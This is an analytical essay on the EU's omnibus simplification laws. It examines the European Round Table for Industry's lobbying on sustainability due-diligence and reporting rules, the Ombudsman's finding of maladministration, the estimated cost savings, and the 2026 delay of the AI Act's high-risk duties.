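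The omnibus law closely matches the ERT's requests on sector standards, civil liability and climate plans, but other business lobbies were making demands as well. The campaign groups that complained about the proposal said the Commission's supporting document mostly described what various business associations wanted from the CS3D. The German government had also suggested a lighter set of reporting standards, which the ERT endorsed as a starting point. The ERT probably strengthened the case for the changes it asked for, but the match alone does not show that any of them depended on its lobbying.

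### Three members object

Some ERT members did not support the whole paper. According to a note at the end, Nestlé and Unilever consider the CSRD and the CS3D to "address legitimate societal concerns". They support only changes to those laws that simplify, clarify, avoid duplication or reduce the overall bureaucratic burden. L'Oréal has the same reservation, but only about the CS3D.

The note does not list the demands that the three companies reject, and "bureaucratic burden" is a broad term. But they would not have needed the note if they had thought everything in the paper was simplification. The demand to remove civil liability fits their conditions least well, because it mainly affects who can sue. Three companies out of more than 50 is a small minority, although the others may not have agreed with every line.

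Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible for simplification, said the Commission's agenda was "not about deregulation" and would achieve the EU's goals "in a smarter and less burdensome way". The ERT similarly argued that companies were moving staff from projects that would make them more sustainable to paperwork about sustainability. That is a good reason to remove useless data points, but not to remove the duty to have a climate plan, which is supposed to lead to such projects.

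### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about how the Commission had prepared the changes to the CS3D. The Commission normally assesses the effects of a major proposal and holds a public consultation of at least 12 weeks. This time it did neither, citing urgency.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, published her findings on 25 November 2025 in *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules*. The Commission had given its departments less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. Its rules require ten working days, or normally at least 48 hours in urgent cases. Most of the guests it invited to discussions in February 2025 came from industry, and it could not explain how it had chosen them. It also had no clear record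 of checking the proposal against the EU's climate goals, which the European Climate Law requires.

Anjinho concluded that these and other failings amounted to maladministration. Her finding also covered two other cases, on migrant smuggling and farm policy proposals. Eight organisations, including ClientEarth and Friends of the Earth Europe, welcomed the finding in the European Coalition for Corporate Justice's *EU watchdog slams Commission's undemocratic environmental rollbacks* (2025).

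The campaign groups also argued that the evidence for the proposal was weak. The Commission relied partly on its impact assessments for the original laws, and the one for the CS3D had supported broad coverage and firm duties. The groups said that if the economy had changed enough to require rewriting the law before it applied, the Commission should have gathered new evidence. Anjinho also had doubts about using old assessments, but she did not judge the evidence itself, which she considered a matter for Parliament and the Council. Her finding shows that the Commission prepared the proposal badly, but does not settle whether the changes were right.

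The Commission replied that its rules on preparing laws are not binding and allow exceptions. It said all the departments had commented in time and had been able to attend a meeting on the Saturday morning. It also argued that companies would soon face the new duties, so it had to propose the delay and the changes together to avoid a longer period of uncertainty. This is a good argument for hurrying the delay but a weaker one for hurrying the rest of the package, because once the EU had postponed the deadlines, it had more time to study the effects of the permanent changes.

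The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) records that Anjinho closed the case in June 2026. The Commission had promised to record and explain future exceptions, and in April had listed four criteria for urgency. One is a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which would allow almost anything the Commission's leaders consider urgent. Anjinho welcomed the reply as constructive overall but found it not clear enough about concrete steps.

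### How much the package saves

The Commission estimated that its first two omnibuses, on sustainability and on EU investment programmes, would save €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. Of this, €4.4 billion would come from the changes to the CSRD and its standards, according to BDO's *The European Commission's first Omnibus arrives*. These estimates are for the proposals. The final law exempts more companies, which should increase the savings, but it omits the limit to direct suppliers and some of the Taxonomy changes, which should reduce them. The estimates also exclude losses to investors and the public.

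Taken at face value, €6.3 billion is about 17% of the €37.5 billion the EU wants to save each year. The European Commission's *Simplification* puts the total savings from all its omnibuses and similar initiatives at over €22 billion a year by the end of July 2026, or nearly 60% of the target. That total includes proposals Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted.

The €6.3 billion that the package would save companies is about 0.8% of Draghi's investment gap of €750–800 billion a year. Companies would not have to invest this money, and could use it for dividends, wages or lower prices instead. Even if they invested all of it, more than 99% of the gap would remain, unless simpler rules also made them willing to invest much more of their other money in Europe.

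## The digital omnibus and the AI Act

When the ERT met von der Leyen in September 2025, it was already looking forward to an omnibus on digital rules. In the October survey that Fiorito analysed, nearly two-thirds of respondents put "revisiting legislation" on advanced technologies such as AI among their top five priorities for the EU. About as many chose protecting strategic industries, and 31% put general simplification first. The answers do not show which obligations members objected to.

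### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that power chatbots and that other companies build products on.

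An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, for example on lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger could be high-risk under Annex I, while AI that only shortens waiting times would not be.

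The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises the high-risk requirements as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Before selling a hiring program, for example, the supplier must check the training data for bias, document how the program works, allow a person to overrule it and show that it is reliable. The supplier must then monitor the program in use.

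The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later.

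Companies can still comply while the standards are missing, because following them is voluntary. The supplier of the hiring program could design its own tests and argue that they satisfy the law, but this would cost more and offer less certainty. Some manufacturers have a harder problem, because product law may let them assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, and member states were also late in setting up the system for approving those assessors.

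### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published its digital omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two proposals, one on the AI Act and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Under the AI Act proposal, the high-risk duties would have started only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for Annex III systems and longer for products. Even without that confirmation, the duties would have started by December 2027 for Annex III systems and by August 2028 for products.

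The Commission consulted more widely than it had for the sustainability omnibus, receiving 513 responses to a four-week call for evidence and 718 to earlier consultations. But it again carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. The EU did have such options, including a shorter delay, fixed dates or an earlier start for the duties that need no standards.

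The Commission estimated savings of €297–433 million, without saying over what period. Even if these savings are yearly, they are at most 7% of what the Commission expected from its first two omnibuses.

### The ERT's March 2026 paper

The ERT (2026) called the proposed delay "a constructive step" but wanted a longer one. In a paper written by a working group of company experts, it asked the EU to postpone all the Act's remaining provisions by 24 months, and to use that time to review the Act and prepare "a revised European AI framework". The ERT did not say when the 24 months would begin. High-risk duties would start in August 2028 and August 2029 if the delay were counted from the original dates, or in December 2029 and August 2030 if it were counted from the Commission's latest dates.

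The paper also asks that standards be ready at least 12 months before the duties apply. That is a reasonable preparation period, since companies have to build new standards into their design and testing. But the ERT wanted to delay the duties until a year after the standards were in place, with no final deadline. Companies' experts help write these standards, so an open-ended delay would give industry less reason to finish them.

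Another request was for an EU list of general-purpose models "deemed compliant", so that companies and national authorities would not have to assess the same model repeatedly. A list could help a company choose a model to build on. The argument about national authorities is weaker, because the Commission already has sole responsibility for supervising these models. It is unclear how the EU would decide which models to list. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and the code of practice it recommends instead carries no presumption of compliance.

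The Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A farmer, for example, can have a tractor's data sent to an independent repair shop. The ERT's main demand on data is that sharing between businesses be "voluntary by default", under codes of conduct that industry would write. It argues that industrial customers can negotiate access for themselves, and that courts cannot undo the damage once a trade secret has leaked.

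The concern about trade secrets is serious, but the ERT's own fallback proposals would largely address it. They would limit compulsory sharing to raw data and let companies refuse to reveal trade secrets, though the user could appeal. Making all sharing voluntary would be deregulation, because a farmer, for example, would lose the right to a tractor's data and could get it only if the manufacturer agreed. A farmer usually can't negotiate with a tractor maker on equal terms, although two large manufacturers may be able to do so with each other.

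### The joint statement and its €500 billion

On 12 March 2026 the ERT and 47 other business organisations signed the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital industries. The signatories wanted the EU to quickly pass a separate law delaying the deadlines, like the one it had passed for sustainability reporting. They also wanted AI in regulated products to come under each product's own safety law instead of directly under the AI Act.

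The statement cites Draghi's estimate of the EU's investment gap and claims that regulatory compliance costs "have grown substantially" and may now reach €500 billion a year. A footnote explains that the €500 billion figure, which a reader could easily take for Draghi's, is DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate. It is "based on Draghi" and adjusts a 2014 figure for the current size of the economy.

This method cannot show that regulation has become more burdensome. It assumes that costs have stayed at the same share of the economy, so the estimate rises whenever the economy grows, even if no rule changes. The 2014 figure also can't include any costs of the AI Act, which the EU adopted ten years later, so the €500 billion estimate is not evidence about AI rules. The estimate is over three times the roughly €150 billion in administrative costs implied by the EU's 25% target, but the two numbers may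 not conflict, because compliance can include much more than paperwork, such as buying safer equipment.

The statement's other figures are more relevant. The Commission's original impact assessment put the cost of a high-risk system for a small or medium-sized company at up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year afterwards. A 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute puts the initial cost at €600,000, including more than €200,000 for outside certification. But of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, so the supplier of a hiring program would not have to pay for one.

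Costs like these could stop a small company from launching a product, but they matter much less to the ERT's members, whose companies average about €55 billion in revenue. A hundred high-risk systems at €600,000 each would cost such a company €60 million, or about 0.1% of its annual revenue. The ERT's paper does not give its own estimate of the AI Act's costs.

### Not ready, or not worth having?

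DIGITALEUROPE's position paper *AI omnibus* (February 2026) distinguishes two complaints that the ERT tends to treat as one. The first is that the Act is "not yet ready to be implemented", and the second is that parts of it need "substantive reconsideration" because they would work badly even if everything needed to implement them were in place.

The evidence for the first complaint is good. The standards were late, the Commission had not finished its guidance, and only a few member states had named their enforcement authorities by the August 2025 deadline. But this evidence supports a delay only until the standards and authorities are ready, and only for duties that depend on them. The high-risk rules also require public bodies to assess how a system may affect people's rights before they use it. A template would help, but they can make a useful assessment without a technical standard.

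To show that the duties themselves hold Europe back, the ERT would need evidence of how much they cost companies once standards exist, and whether they lead companies to drop products or develop them elsewhere. It would also have to weigh those losses against the harm the duties prevent. Nobody could have measured these effects in March 2026, because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. The best evidence available was forecasts and surveys of executives, and neither is strong enough to justify rewriting the Act.

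The ERT could reply that if the EU waits for better evidence, companies will have to pay for systems and staff to follow rules that the EU may later drop. That is a real cost, especially for a small company. But with the 24-month review, the EU would have redesigned the high-risk rules without ever seeing how they worked in practice.

### What waiting costs other people

A delay saves companies money now but leaves people without the protection the duties were meant to provide. If a biased program rejects someone's job application in early 2027, its supplier will have had no duty under the Act to check the training data for bias. The applicant can still use discrimination and data protection law, but usually only after the harm has happened, and only if they find out that the software was to blame. In the paper that requested a longer delay, the ERT also asked for companies to be able to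 refuse more requests from people for their own data. It singled out disputes with staff, where it said people use such requests for "fishing expeditions".

Some effects will outlast the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A supplier that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Frequent updates will probably bring many other systems under the rules, but suppliers may put off improvements to stay exempt.

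AI is also changing quickly enough for a delay of a year or more to matter. The same law bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and its preamble cites "technological and societal developments" since 2024 as a reason. Legislators had found a gap in the Act within two years of adopting it. Rapid change is a better argument for standards that the EU can update easily than for waiting, because a standard may soon be out of date whether it is finished in a hurry or after a delay.

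The Commission said its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the same systems would face the same requirements. This ignores the people affected before the requirements start. The final law gives a better reason for the delay, which is that without standards and authorities, the duties would have cost more than expected. Often there would also have been no authority to enforce them. Unenforced duties give weak protection, although they would still have given careful companies a reason to test their systems.

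Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU gained time without fixing the problem. On this view, the delay is a poor compromise, since it postpones the protection and leaves companies facing much the same burden later.

### What the EU adopted

Industry had asked Parliament and the Council to split the delay from the rest of the AI proposal, but they passed the whole proposal in under eight months. They had expected a deal in late April 2026, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they disagreed over the product safety laws in Annex I. They reached a deal in May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions in June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were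 due to start.

| | Commission, November 2025 | ERT, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Six months after support is ready, December 2027 at the latest | One year after standards are ready, and a 24-month postponement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | Longer after support is ready, August 2028 at the latest | Same | 2 August 2028 |
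| Overlap with product safety law | Simpler procedures | "Streamlined interaction" | Machinery moved to its own law; possible exemptions for other products |
| EU list of compliant general-purpose models | Not among the main changes | Create one | Not mentioned in the preamble |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Move it from companies to governments | No request | Companies keep a weaker duty |
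| Registering systems that suppliers judge not to be high-risk | Drop | No request | Keep, with less information |

The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products, which is less than the ERT wanted, and there was no pause for a full review. Parliament and the Council also kept two duties that the Commission had proposed to lift from companies, though in a lighter form. Other parts of the Act were not delayed as much. New systems that generate text, images or sound have had to mark their output as artificial since August 2026, and older ones since 2 December, when the ban on sexual images also took effect.

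Industry did better on overlapping rules. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements in their own safety law. The Commission must write these requirements by August 2028, and they must give protection consistent with the AI Act. If it does so on time, this will be simplification, because manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow and workers will be as safe as before. For products such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can waive an AI Act requirement if the product's own law protects people equally well. The signatories of the joint statement had wanted all these products to be treated like machinery.

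The ERT had also asked for guidance on what counts as a "safety component". The EU went further and changed the definition, which now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance. But the definition depends on the purpose the supplier declares, so suppliers have some room to avoid the high-risk rules by the way they describe a system.

The data-sharing demand belongs to the other half of the digital omnibus. The Council of the EU's June 2026 statement *Artificial Intelligence* explains that legislators put the AI deadlines first because August was so close, and the law they adopted leaves the Data Act unchanged.

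The final law also removed the link between standards and the start of the duties. Companies have firm dates to plan for, but the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready. Under the ERT's 12-month rule, the standards for high-risk uses would have been due by 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament, only one standard, on quality management, was out by late October, and the standards bodies were still working on the rest. If they are not much further along by mid-2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another delay.
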